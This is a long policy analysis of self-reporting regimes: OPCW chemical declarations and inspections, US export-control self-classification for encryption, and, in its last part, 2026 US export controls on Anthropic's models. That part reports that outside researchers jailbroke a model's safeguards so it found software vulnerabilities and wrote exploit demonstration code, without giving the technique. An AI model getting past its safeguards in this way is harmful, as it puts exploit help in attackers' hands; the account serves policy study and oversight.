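Ninety states declared relevant activities for 2024, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Of these, 69 (77%) met the deadline of 31 March 2025. Belgium missed it by a day, and Kuwait's declaration arrived almost a year late. For 2025, 66 states with activities to declare filed by the deadline, including China, Germany, India, Japan and the United States.

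Slightly fewer states are fully on time than these figures show. The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) explains in a footnote that the Secretariat counts a whole declaration as punctual if a state sends the part for one category on time, even if the other parts come later. Punctuality has still improved a good deal. The number of late states peaked at 48 for 2003, fell to eight for 2018, rose to 28 in the first year of the pandemic and was 20 for 2023.

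States file forecasts more reliably. For Schedule 1, 21 of 24 states met the 2 October 2025 deadline for 2026 forecasts, according to the OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025). For Schedules 2 and 3, the OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Anticipated Activities* (2025) lists 35 states that had activities to declare and met the November deadline, and only two more that filed later. Far fewer states have to file forecasts, and most of these states have a substantial chemical industry and presumably an experienced national authority.

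The states that send nothing are harder to interpret. A state with no declarable activity may send a "nil declaration" saying so, but the treaty does not require it. Eleven states did so for 2024, and the OPCW heard nothing from a further 92 members. Most of them probably have no relevant industry, but the OPCW cannot tell from silence alone whether a state has nothing to declare, has forgotten to file or is hiding a plant. The Secretariat can only follow up the cases that seem odd. In 2024 it wrote to eight states that had declared activities for 2022 and then nothing for 2023. Making nil declarations compulsory would be a simple improvement, since filing one would take a small country a few minutes and would put a false answer on record.

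### Routine inspections

Every declared Schedule 1 facility is open to inspection. For Schedule 2, the Secretariat chooses sites according to the risk posed by the chemical, the plant and the work done there, and keeps the exact timing of visits unpredictable. It must give the government at least 48 hours' notice. An inspection lasts up to 96 hours unless both sides agree to extend it, and no site receives more than two a year under these rules.

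At the dye company, the inspectors would compare production records with the declaration, look for signs that someone had diverted the chemical, and check that the site was not making anything on Schedule 1. They may look at storage areas, pipes, control equipment, waste and the outside of the reactors, and take samples. The site is subject to inspection because of the quantity of the chemical it handles, but on the first visit the inspectors also make their own assessment of the risk it poses, including its "capability and convertibility for initiating production, storage and filling of toxic chemicals".

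Inspections of Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs are lighter. The Secretariat picks sites partly at random, but also weighs geographical spread and what it knows about each site. It gives at least 120 hours' notice, and the visit lasts no more than 24 hours. The particular aim at a Schedule 3 site is to confirm that it has no Schedule 1 chemicals, according to the text of Part VIII published by FAS, a US scientists' organisation.

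By the end of August 2025, the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 states. According to the OPCW (2025), its members approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, in a budget that allotted about €33 million to all verification in 2026. In *Agenda Item 13* (2025), India pointed out that 241 a year had been normal before the pandemic and urged the Secretariat to return to that number. Because the OPCW's members fix the number in advance, any shortfall is visible and a member can complain about it, whereas the 2026 US research policy only caps its audits.

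Even so, inspectors visit few sites in any one year. There are probably around 5,000 declared industrial sites worldwide, so 210 inspections would reach about 4% of them. In Britain, inspectors visited six OCPFs in 2024 and three in 2025. At those rates, an organisation with one such site would be inspected roughly once every 11 to 22 years. All five British inspections in 2025, including those of two defence facilities at Porton Down, ended without unresolved issues.

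A dishonest company might accept the risk that inspection poses at an OCPF. The risk is larger at a Schedule 2 site, where inspectors come more often and stay longer. Routine inspections also cover only the sites governments have declared, and more money would not change that.

### Protecting trade secrets

Chemical companies helped negotiate these rules and worried about losing trade secrets. An inspector from another country might later work for a competitor, and a sample could reveal a process that took years to develop.

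The treaty protects them partly through managed access, a set of methods for answering an inspector's question without showing everything. A company may cover equipment, put away documents, log off computers, or limit the analysis of a sample to whether it contains a scheduled chemical. In routine Schedule 2 inspections, these rules apply when inspectors ask to go beyond the declared plant and the site has no agreement covering that access. If the state refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern another way.

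The Confidentiality Annex governs the information after it leaves the site. The OPCW may ask only for the minimum it needs, and states label what they send by sensitivity. Staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them until five years after they leave, and the director-general can discipline those who break them. A separate commission settles disputes in which a state accuses the organisation of a breach. The OPCW's deputy head told the *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) that the policy is essential because verification is so intrusive.

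Other governments see less than the OPCW does. On request, the Secretariat gives them a list of declared Schedule 2 sites with each site's name, address, main activities and chemicals. Part VII leaves production capacity, the quantities made and the customers' line of business off this list. A foreign government can learn from the list that the dye company makes the chemical, but not how much it makes or could make. The compromise seems reasonable, although it means other members must rely on a small international staff to notice a capacity that doesn't fit the stated purpose.

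### Challenge inspections

The treaty also gives every member a much stronger power, to demand a short-notice inspection of any place in another member state, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41 member states on the OPCW's Executive Council vote against it. The inspected state can still use managed access, and it has up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country to let inspectors inside the perimeter.

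No state had requested a challenge inspection by October 2025, more than 28 years after the treaty came into force. The OPCW practises them in exercises. The possibility of an inspection may have some deterrent effect, but it is hard to say how much when none has taken place. A government that asks for an inspection has to make a public accusation, may expose its intelligence sources, and looks foolish if the team finds nothing. The accused state could also retaliate with a request of its own.

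The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) reminds governments that only they can act on credible allegations of chemical weapons use, because the Secretariat cannot start an investigation on its own initiative.

### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the treaty in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. Like every new member, it then had to declare under Article III, normally within 30 days, whether it had chemical weapons or plants built to make them. A state that declares any is admitting to something the treaty bans, and must get rid of them. Industrial declarations under Article VI cover lawful business, so a dye company that declares 12 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical can carry on with its work.

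An international operation removed and destroyed more than 1,300 tons of chemicals that Syria had declared, and the OPCW verified in January 2016 that the destruction was complete. But its staff could never confirm that the declaration was accurate and complete. They also documented numerous chemical attacks after Syria joined the convention, and identified the Syrian armed forces as responsible for some of them. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights.

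Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities promised to cooperate. According to the OPCW (2026), inspectors had resolved only seven of 26 issues with the declaration by March 2026. Since March 2025, they had visited 20 of more than 100 locations that might have belonged to the weapons programme, and had taken 19 samples. They had also collected about 6,000 documents, and in January the new government handed over 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages. Assad's government may have been required to declare at least two of the locations.

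The work is slow. Conflict in the region had put further site visits on hold, though interviews and document reviews continued, according to a UN briefing on 10 March in Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). In July the Executive Council adopted a draft decision from Qatar on restoring Syria's rights, according to a Qatari statement in Libnanews' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026). The director-general still reports on Syria every month. The OPCW (2026) issued the 152nd report for the period to 23 May, and the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's catalogue *OPCW institutional documents* lists the 157th under 26 October 2026.

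Syria is weak evidence about ordinary industrial declarations, because a government hiding a weapons programme has far more reason to lie than a company making dyes. But it does show what a dishonest declaration can achieve. The true parts led to the destruction of a large stockpile, and the false parts gave inspectors specific claims to check against samples and documents, which helped them identify 26 issues. They could not settle most of those issues while the government that had made the declaration controlled the sites and archives. No other member demanded a challenge inspection during those years, although they could have done so at any time.

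### Novichok and the slow growth of a list

In March 2018 somebody smeared a nerve agent on a door handle in Salisbury, England. It nearly killed Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter. That July a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after handling a perfume bottle that contained the same agent. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

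The poison belonged to a group of Soviet-designed nerve agents called Novichok. A Russian chemist had revealed the programme in the early 1990s, but the agents were not on any of the Convention's schedules. In 2013 the OPCW's scientific advisers had said they had too little information to comment on whether such agents existed.

The general purpose criterion nevertheless made it illegal to use Novichok as a weapon from the day the treaty came into force. But a laboratory that made a Novichok agent for defensive research did not have to declare it, and was not subject to the limits and inspections that applied to Schedule 1 nerve agents made for the same purpose.

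Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of the agents to Schedule 1 in October 2018, and Russia proposed its own list. The members adopted two decisions by consensus in November 2019, one from each side. These were the first changes to the schedules, and they took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. That was fairly quick given that Russia and its accusers both had to agree, but it was more than 25 years after the first public reports of the programme.

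Some of the new entries describe families of chemicals by their structure, as the select agent list does with conotoxins. They still did not cover the nerve agent that the OPCW found in the blood of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, although it resembled the newly listed Novichok agents. Navalny had fallen ill on a flight over Siberia in August 2020, about ten weeks after the change took effect.

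Defining wider families would cover more variants, but also more harmless chemicals and the companies that make them. Each entry also reveals which structures governments consider a concern. States had been reluctant for years to publish such details about Novichok because they feared helping someone make it. A list of dangerous capabilities can itself be an information hazard, since more precise descriptions make it easier for companies to comply but may also be more useful to an attacker.

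## Export-control self-classification: the exporter decides what its product can do

Companies that export from the United States classify their own products against a published list, as chemical companies do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The export list is much longer, and most exporters never have to explain their classifications to anyone. If the product's category does not need a licence for the destination, the company can ship it. Some exporters of encryption products, however, must report their classifications to the government.

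The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The regulations mainly cover dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses.

### Reading the Commerce Control List

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are Parts 730 to 774 of eCFR's *Title 15*. Part 774 contains the Commerce Control List (CCL), which the Bureau of Industry and Security divides into ten categories, numbered 0 to 9. Many of its entries come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that agree on common lists of dual-use items, and the United States adds some of its own.

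Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 5D002, the code for most controlled encryption software, the 5 stands for telecommunications and information security, the D for software, and the first 0 for a national security control. Ordinary consumer encryption software is classified as 5D992, where the 9 in place of the first 0 marks a much lighter control.

Many entries contain a numerical limit, such as the accuracy of a machine tool. The limit for most encryption products is a key length of 56 bits, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Key Length*. This figure applies to symmetric encryption, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts the data. Current products often use 256-bit keys, which allow 2²⁰⁰ times as many possibilities. The test is easy to apply, but almost every modern product exceeds the limit, so it does little to distinguish sensitive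 products from harmless ones.

The EAR set out an order of review, which in outline has four steps:

1. Decide whether another agency has sole control of the product. Encryption designed for military or intelligence use may be on the State Department's US Munitions List, in which case the EAR do not apply.
2. Check the CCL's own entries for military items and spacecraft.
3. Compare the product's functions and specifications with the remaining entries.
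4. If no entry fits, assign the product to EAR99, the residual class for everything else that the EAR cover.

Most ordinary consumer goods are EAR99. Companies can usually export them without a licence, unless the destination is under embargo, the customer is on a restricted list or the buyer plans to use them in a weapons programme.

An exporter that classifies a product as EAR99 has concluded that nothing on the list describes it. This conclusion resembles the negative attestation in the 2026 research policy, but exporters do not normally have to sign or file it. It can also be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. When BIS removed two sub-entries for minor encryption items, GW Thompson Law warned exporters not to assume that their products had become EAR99, because another entry on the list might still describe them.

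The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seldom requires exporters to have it confirm an EAR99 classification. Its *Part 740* contains an exception for farm exports to Cuba. Anyone who wants to send fertiliser, western red cedar or live horses under that rule must first have an official ruling that the goods are EAR99.

Once the exporter has an ECCN, it checks the reasons for control against a chart of countries. If the chart shows that the product needs a licence, one of the EAR's licence exceptions may remove the requirement. By using an exception, a company certifies that it meets the conditions. If the shipment needs an electronic export filing, the company must enter the ECCN and the exception's code, so the government receives the classification but not the reasoning behind it. Software downloads do not normally need such a filing.

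A parameter list can also miss a new product. BIS can place such a product in a temporary category until it decides on a permanent entry, and it can send a single company an "is informed" letter that requires a licence whatever the product's classification.

### Asking BIS to decide

An exporter that is unsure how to classify a product can submit a classification request and let BIS decide, though for most products the request is optional. Exporters call BIS's ruling a CCATS, after the system that tracks it.

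A ruling gives the company something to rely on if officials later question a shipment, but the company has to wait, hand over technical details and risk a stricter classification than it would have chosen itself. Companies have a good reason to ask about borderline products when a mistake would be expensive, but much less reason if they have already found a convenient reading of the rules and suspect that BIS would reject it.

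The encryption rules deal with this by taking the choice away for more sensitive products.

### License Exception ENC

Encryption protects bank payments and medical records, but it also prevents intelligence agencies from reading the messages of people they are watching. Section 742.15 of the EAR requires exporters to get a licence to send most controlled encryption items anywhere except Canada. License Exception ENC, in section 740.17, removes that requirement for most products and customers, but not for exports to a few countries, including Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

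What an exporter must do depends on the product:

| Product | Before the first export | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mass-market product, such as a consumer messaging app | Self-classify | Keep records |
| Other finished product with standard encryption | Self-classify | List it in an annual report |
| Encryption chips and software libraries that are not mass-market, or any product with non-standard encryption | Classification request and 30-day wait | Keep records |
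| Advanced network vulnerability analysis and digital forensics tools | Classification request and 30-day wait | Report sales twice a year |
| High-capacity network equipment, hacking tools for testing networks, unpublished source code | Classification request and 30-day wait, plus a licence for some government customers | Report sales twice a year |

"Non-standard" encryption means proprietary or unpublished methods. Officials need the company's help to understand these methods because they can't look them up as they can a published standard.

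The 30-day wait resembles a licensing process, except that the company may export without a ruling if BIS has not objected by the end of the period. The period starts when BIS registers a complete request, and BIS can pause it while seeking more information. For most sales to customers in a group of mainly allied countries, the company can start exporting as soon as it submits the request.

With the request, the company must answer a technical questionnaire, *Supplement No. 6 to Part 742*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The company must provide brochures, data sheets, specifications and earlier classifications, and describe the encryption methods and key lengths. It needs a new ruling if it later changes the encryption or another feature that affects eligibility, such as speed, but not if it issues a patch or renames the product. If it only lengthens the keys, it can send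 BIS a short report before exporting the upgraded version.

Companies must send sales reports by 1 August for the first half of the year and by 1 February for the second half. The reports list the products, quantities, and recipients' names and addresses for exports to every country except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. A company that sells through a distributor must name the final customer only if it collects that information anyway. Free anonymous downloads are exempt, so BIS may receive no reports on copies of a free product even if it receives reports on every copy of a paid one.

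All these requests and reports go to BIS and to the ENC Encryption Request Coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the National Security Agency is based. The government therefore has technical experts available to read them, unlike many of the universities that had to judge dual-use research.

### A VPN application

A hypothetical company in Colorado makes a virtual private network (VPN) application, which encrypts the traffic between a laptop and an office network so that nobody in between can read it. The company sells it to law firms in Germany and Brazil, negotiates each price and sends engineers to help with installation. The application uses AES, a published encryption standard, with 256-bit keys. It can handle 180 megabits per second (Mbps).

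The company did not design the application for military or intelligence use, so the EAR apply. According to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the main encryption entry covers products whose primary function is information security, digital communications, networking or computing. A VPN clearly fits that description, and its keys are far longer than the 56-bit threshold. Because the product is software, its classification is 5D002 unless it qualifies as mass-market.

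A product qualifies only if, among other things, it is on sale to the public without restriction, has a price that buyers can find without asking the seller, and needs little help to install. This application does not meet the price and installation conditions, so it stays in 5D002.

The company must next check whether the product belongs to a group that needs a classification request. VPN products that count as "network infrastructure" need one if they can encrypt at least 250 Mbps in total, but this one is too slow. The company hasn't customised it for a government, and customers can't easily change the encryption. It is a finished application rather than a software library, and its encryption is standard. The company can therefore classify the product itself and export it the same day.

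By 1 February of the following year, it must email a spreadsheet with the 12 fields in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 742*:

| Field | The company's entry |
|---|---|
| Product name | The application's name, in 50 characters or less |
| Model number | NONE |
| Manufacturer | SELF |
| ECCN | 5D002 |
| Authorization type | ENC |
| Item type | Virtual private networking (VPN), from a list of 49 types |
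| Submitter name, telephone number, e-mail address and mailing address | The company's contact details, in four fields |
| Non-U.S. components | YES, if any of its products contain encryption components from foreign suppliers |
| Non-U.S. manufacturing locations | NONE, or the cities and countries |

The company must write its mailing address without commas, because the file format uses them to separate the fields.

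The report has no field for the key length, the encryption method, the speed or the customers. BIS therefore could not tell from it whether the application runs at 180 Mbps or 1,800 Mbps, or whether the company chose the right category. Officials learn from the report that the product exists and whom to contact.

The company needs to list each product only once. In a year with no new products, it must email both offices to say that nothing has changed. This email is a compulsory version of the nil declaration that states may send to the OPCW. But the requirement applies only to companies that already file reports, so BIS hears nothing from a company that has wrongly decided it has nothing to report.

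If the company started selling the same application in an app store at a fixed price, and customers got no help from its engineers, the application would probably become mass-market software under 5D992, and the company would not have to report it. The encryption would be identical, and the application might reach a million people instead of a few hundred lawyers. For ordinary products, whether a company must file the annual report depends more on how it sells its encryption than on how strong the encryption is.

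If an update increases the speed to 400 Mbps, the company must decide the harder question of whether the application is network infrastructure. A note in the rule says that medium or large businesses, governments, and telephone or internet companies typically operate such products. The company might argue that its application runs on individual laptops in small law firms. An official might reply that it still provides a VPN, which the definition expressly includes. If the official is right, the company must submit a request, wait 30 days before selling the new version in Brazil, and report its sales twice a year. It will also need a licence for some foreign government customers.

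Section 740.17 is confusing even about the simpler case. Its introduction describes self-classified products as "excluded from paragraph (e) reporting requirements", but paragraph (e) requires companies to file an annual report for some of those products. The drafters presumably meant to exclude them only from the sales reports, and a cautious company would file the annual report.

### From munitions licences to notification

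Until late 1996, the State Department treated most strong encryption as a munition, and companies generally needed a licence to export it. Netscape, then the leading maker of web browsers, offered Americans a browser with 128-bit keys and most foreigners one with 40-bit keys. In November 1996 President Clinton ordered commercial encryption moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List (CCL), as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Simplification* (2008) records. Exporters still needed licences for most products with strong encryption.

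Licensing became harder to defend as the internet grew. Foreign programmers could write strong encryption themselves, and anyone could copy published code across a border in seconds. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, also challenged the licensing rules as unconstitutional. A federal appeals court ruled in May 1999 that the rules violated his freedom of speech, but it later withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case.

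In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration (2000), as BIS was then called, stopped requiring export licenses for much publicly available source code. Programmers could publish it if they sent the government its internet address or a copy. In October the Bureau of Export Administration (2000) extended the change to free programs compiled from such code and provided an email address for the notices.

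Controls on commercial products loosened more slowly. The January 2000 rule freed mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits after officials had reviewed them. A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule (2002) also let companies export stronger mass-market products to most countries after a 30-day review. BIS's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) abolished the wait for less sensitive products. Companies registered with BIS, began exporting immediately and sent in an annual list of the products they had classified themselves. BIS dropped the separate registration in 2016.

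The latest large cuts to encryption reporting came in a rule of 29 March 2021, which also included changes agreed by the Wassenaar countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021). Programmers no longer have to email the internet address of most public source code, according to Jones Day's *Commerce Reduces Requirements Relating to Mass-Market Encryption Items and Publicly Available Software* (2021). Companies no longer list most mass-market products in the annual report, and the only mass-market items still in it are certain components and related software, according to *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls, Reporting Requirements*. The rule also let companies classify many of those components themselves instead of submitting a request. Arnold & Porter's *DOC Eliminates Mass Market Encryption Reporting* (2021) notes that most encryption libraries probably did not benefit, because their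 primary function is information security.

### What the government gave up

These changes gave companies speed and certainty, and foreign customers better security. The 2021 rule also removed a burden on programmers, who previously had to write to the government before they could publish code freely. Goodwin (2021), a law firm, called this a "subtle but important win for free speech".

The information that BIS stopped requiring in 2021 was probably of little use. A notice about public source code contained little more than a public web address, and officials can find mass-market products in shops and app stores. The notices provided a central index and might have drawn attention to an unusual program early, but it is hard to say how often anyone used them for this.

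BIS had given up more information in 2010. Before then, officials could examine the technical details of most new commercial encryption products before companies exported them. They now routinely receive those details only for the more sensitive groups. For everything else, they rely on 12 reported fields that leave out most of what matters. BIS may have decided that ordinary encryption was no longer worth reviewing, which seems reasonable given how common it had become.

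The government first stopped refusing most exports, then stopped reviewing many of them in advance, and finally stopped collecting some of the notices. Each change made sense once strong encryption was widely available abroad, so this history doesn't show that notification failed. But BIS kept the 56-bit limit and added exceptions, so companies must still work through a complicated rule to learn that an ordinary product needs no report.

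### Records, disclosure and penalties

Exporters must generally keep their records for five years and produce them on request. For encryption, BIS can also demand more technical information about a product or its eligibility for License Exception ENC. The company has 14 days to answer, with a possible extension of another 14. If it doesn't answer, BIS can suspend its use of the exception for that product.

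A company that discovers a mistake can make a voluntary self-disclosure to BIS. It sends an initial notice and then a full account, normally within 180 days. Under BIS's penalty guidelines, disclosure roughly halves the starting figure for a fine. In April 2023 BIS announced that it would treat a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as a reason for a heavier penalty, and it added this to the guidelines in 2024. The policy gives companies a strong reason to report serious violations they know about, but they can still avoid having to decide whether to disclose by not looking for violations.

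A company that discloses its own violations can still be fined. In 2014 Wind River Systems, a software subsidiary of Intel, agreed to pay $750,000 for unlicensed encryption exports that it had reported to BIS.

The maximum civil penalty for each violation is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A wilful violation is a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from taking part in exports under the EAR and could be worse than a fine for a large exporter.

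### Seagate's hard drives

The largest penalty of this kind concerned whether the EAR covered the product at all, a question that comes before the ECCN in the order of review. It did not involve encryption or a wrong ECCN.

BIS had put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on its Entity List, so exporters needed a licence to send Huawei anything that the EAR covered. In August 2020 BIS widened the foreign direct product rule, under which the EAR can cover goods made abroad with certain US technology, software or equipment. Seagate, a US maker of hard drives, kept selling foreign-made drives to Huawei without a licence. Before the settlement, Seagate argued that the EAR did not cover these drives.

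The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) disagreed. Compliance Week reports that Seagate sold Huawei more than 7.4 million drives, worth over $1.1 billion, between August 2020 and September 2021. JD Supra reports 429 alleged violations. In April 2023 two Seagate companies agreed to pay $300 million, which BIS called the largest standalone administrative penalty in its history. They also accepted several years of audits and a five-year denial order, which BIS suspended. Seagate admitted the conduct described in the order, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Civil Penalty Related to Exports to Huawei* (2023).

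The penalty was about $40 per drive, and the drives sold for roughly $150 on average. BIS estimated that the penalty was more than double Seagate's profits on the sales (Arnold & Porter, 2023), which implies profits below $150 million.

In WTTL's *Seagate Fined $300 Million for Huawei Violations*, Matthew Axelrod, then the head of export enforcement at BIS, says that Seagate's competitors had stopped selling to Huawei because of the rule. A new and complicated rule can confuse an honest company, and a settlement does not test the company's arguments in court. But Seagate's reading of the rule was more profitable than its competitors' because it let Seagate keep a large customer they had given up.

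### Knowledge of the product and profit from a lenient reading

The case for self-classification is that a company's engineers know the product far better than officials do. They know how fast the VPN runs and whether a customer can change its encryption, whereas BIS would have to read documents or run tests to find out. BIS also could not classify every product that US companies export. If it tried, most of its work would be confirming that ordinary goods are EAR99.

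Companies also err by being too cautious. An unsure compliance officer may treat an uncontrolled product as controlled, because a licence application costs less than a violation. The error delays sales without making anyone safer. BIS may never hear about it, since a company that abandons a sale has nothing to file.

The argument against self-classification is that companies save money by choosing the lighter category. Seagate's penalty gives a rough idea of how strong this temptation can be. If a company expects to lose twice its profit when BIS catches it, the sales are still profitable on average as long as the chance of being caught is below one half. This calculation leaves out legal costs, damage to the company's reputation and the threat of a denial order or prison, which all make breaking the rules less attractive. Seagate was also unusually likely to be caught because its rivals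 could see what it was doing. A small software company that puts a VPN in the wrong category is much less likely to attract attention.

An exporter has more room to choose a lenient reading when a rule depends on something nobody can measure, such as whether large businesses "typically" operate that kind of product. A speed threshold leaves less room, because anyone who buys a copy of the VPN can measure whether it encrypts more than 250 Mbps, and a competitor that has waited 30 days for its own ruling has a reason to check. Mistakes can also spread, because resellers may rely on the maker's own classification for ordinary encryption products.

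There seems to be no public estimate of how often exporters misclassify their products. Penalty cases are a poor guide, since BIS discovers only some violations and pursues the more serious ones. Voluntary disclosures leave out companies that never noticed their mistake or decided not to report it.

BIS could estimate the rate for encryption with a random audit, like the one the 2026 research policy allows for negative attestations. It could draw products from the annual reports, ask for the technical details companies supply with a classification request, and classify each product itself. But this audit would miss companies that wrongly treat their products as mass-market or EAR99, because those products never appear in the reports. BIS would have to draw a second sample from app stores and company catalogues to find them.

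## Export controls applied to AI models: the 2025 rule on weights and the 2026 order to Anthropic

The Commerce Control List had no entry specifically for AI models until January 2025. That month, in President Biden's last week in office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule known as the AI diffusion rule. Most of it concerned advanced chips, but it also created ECCN 4E091 for model weights. In the code, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology.

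According to the law firm King & Spalding, the entry covered only models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and excluded all open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. A companion rule extended the control to weights that companies produced abroad on advanced chips made with US technology.

A developer could have classified its own model quickly, using only the amount of compute it had used and whether it had published the weights. If the entry applied, the developer would generally have needed a licence or a licence exception to send the weights abroad. Like the 56-bit limit for encryption, the test was easy to apply but gave little indication of what a product could do. It also allowed a foreign army to download a published model, while a closed model of the same ability needed a licence. A practical reason for this difference, as Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce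 Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, is that nobody can contain weights once they are public.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS formally deleted 4E091 only in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) records, though many accounts treat the 2025 announcement as the end of the entry. The United States therefore still had an unenforced export classification for model weights in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted two models by a different route.

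### Three days after release

The models belonged to Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude series. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic had shared a model called Mythos with a small group of companies and institutions, warning that it was too good at finding software security flaws to be distributed more widely. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests.

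Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the model's safeguards before release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters in the Miami Herald, 2026). Nobody has published a document recording that approval, and it is unclear what legal effect it would have had.

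Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around some of the safeguards, and the government learned of their report. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026). Another blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Neither of Anthropic's two public statements on the dispute mentions a request to pause.

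At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). "Foreign person" covers everyone except US citizens and lawful residents, so it included some of Anthropic's staff. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to a customer's later lawsuit described in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

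Reports differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. The Miami Herald reports that the letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. News Times reports that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Both can be true, since the letter named a kind of risk but apparently gave no evidence for it. Anthropic said on the day that it had received only verbal evidence.

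### Anthropic's account, and the way back

Anthropic gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the dispute ended. It says the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tested could produce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone who has the Amazon report can repeat the comparison.

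On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that he reserved the right to change the list at any time, and that Fable 5 stayed blocked. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which makes sense if officials trusted a list of known users more than the filters on a model open to everyone.

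The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also agreed, in exchange for the lifting of the controls, to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to help write standards for later models.

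Anthropic promises to give government testers expanded early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promises to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

### What the letter could require

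Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which imposed the licence requirement on one company immediately and without public comment. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Commerce had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds for the letter to Anthropic. The first was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela. The section belongs to Part 744, which deals with dangerous uses and users, whatever the product's ECCN.

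The second ground was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, questioned its use in a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the same section of the law requires before it identifies a technology for control.

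The first ground also fits the order poorly, because it concerns a short list of countries, while the order applied equally to a French bank and a Canadian engineer living in Seattle. Commerce could answer that diversion by definition involves a third party, and that a Chinese intelligence officer can easily open an account in another country's name. But this reasoning would justify worldwide controls on almost any online service that a foreign spy might find useful. Mayer Brown considers a licence requirement on every foreign person, regardless of country or use, unprecedented.

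### Whether answering a prompt is an export

An "is informed" letter lets BIS require a license without relying on an ECCN, but there must still be an export. Under the regulations, the relevant kinds of export are sending or taking an item out of the United States and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country (a "deemed export").

Suppose an engineer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question. Anthropic's model computes an answer, typically on a server in the United States, and sends back text. The engineer never receives the weights. Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might be trying to control in such a case:

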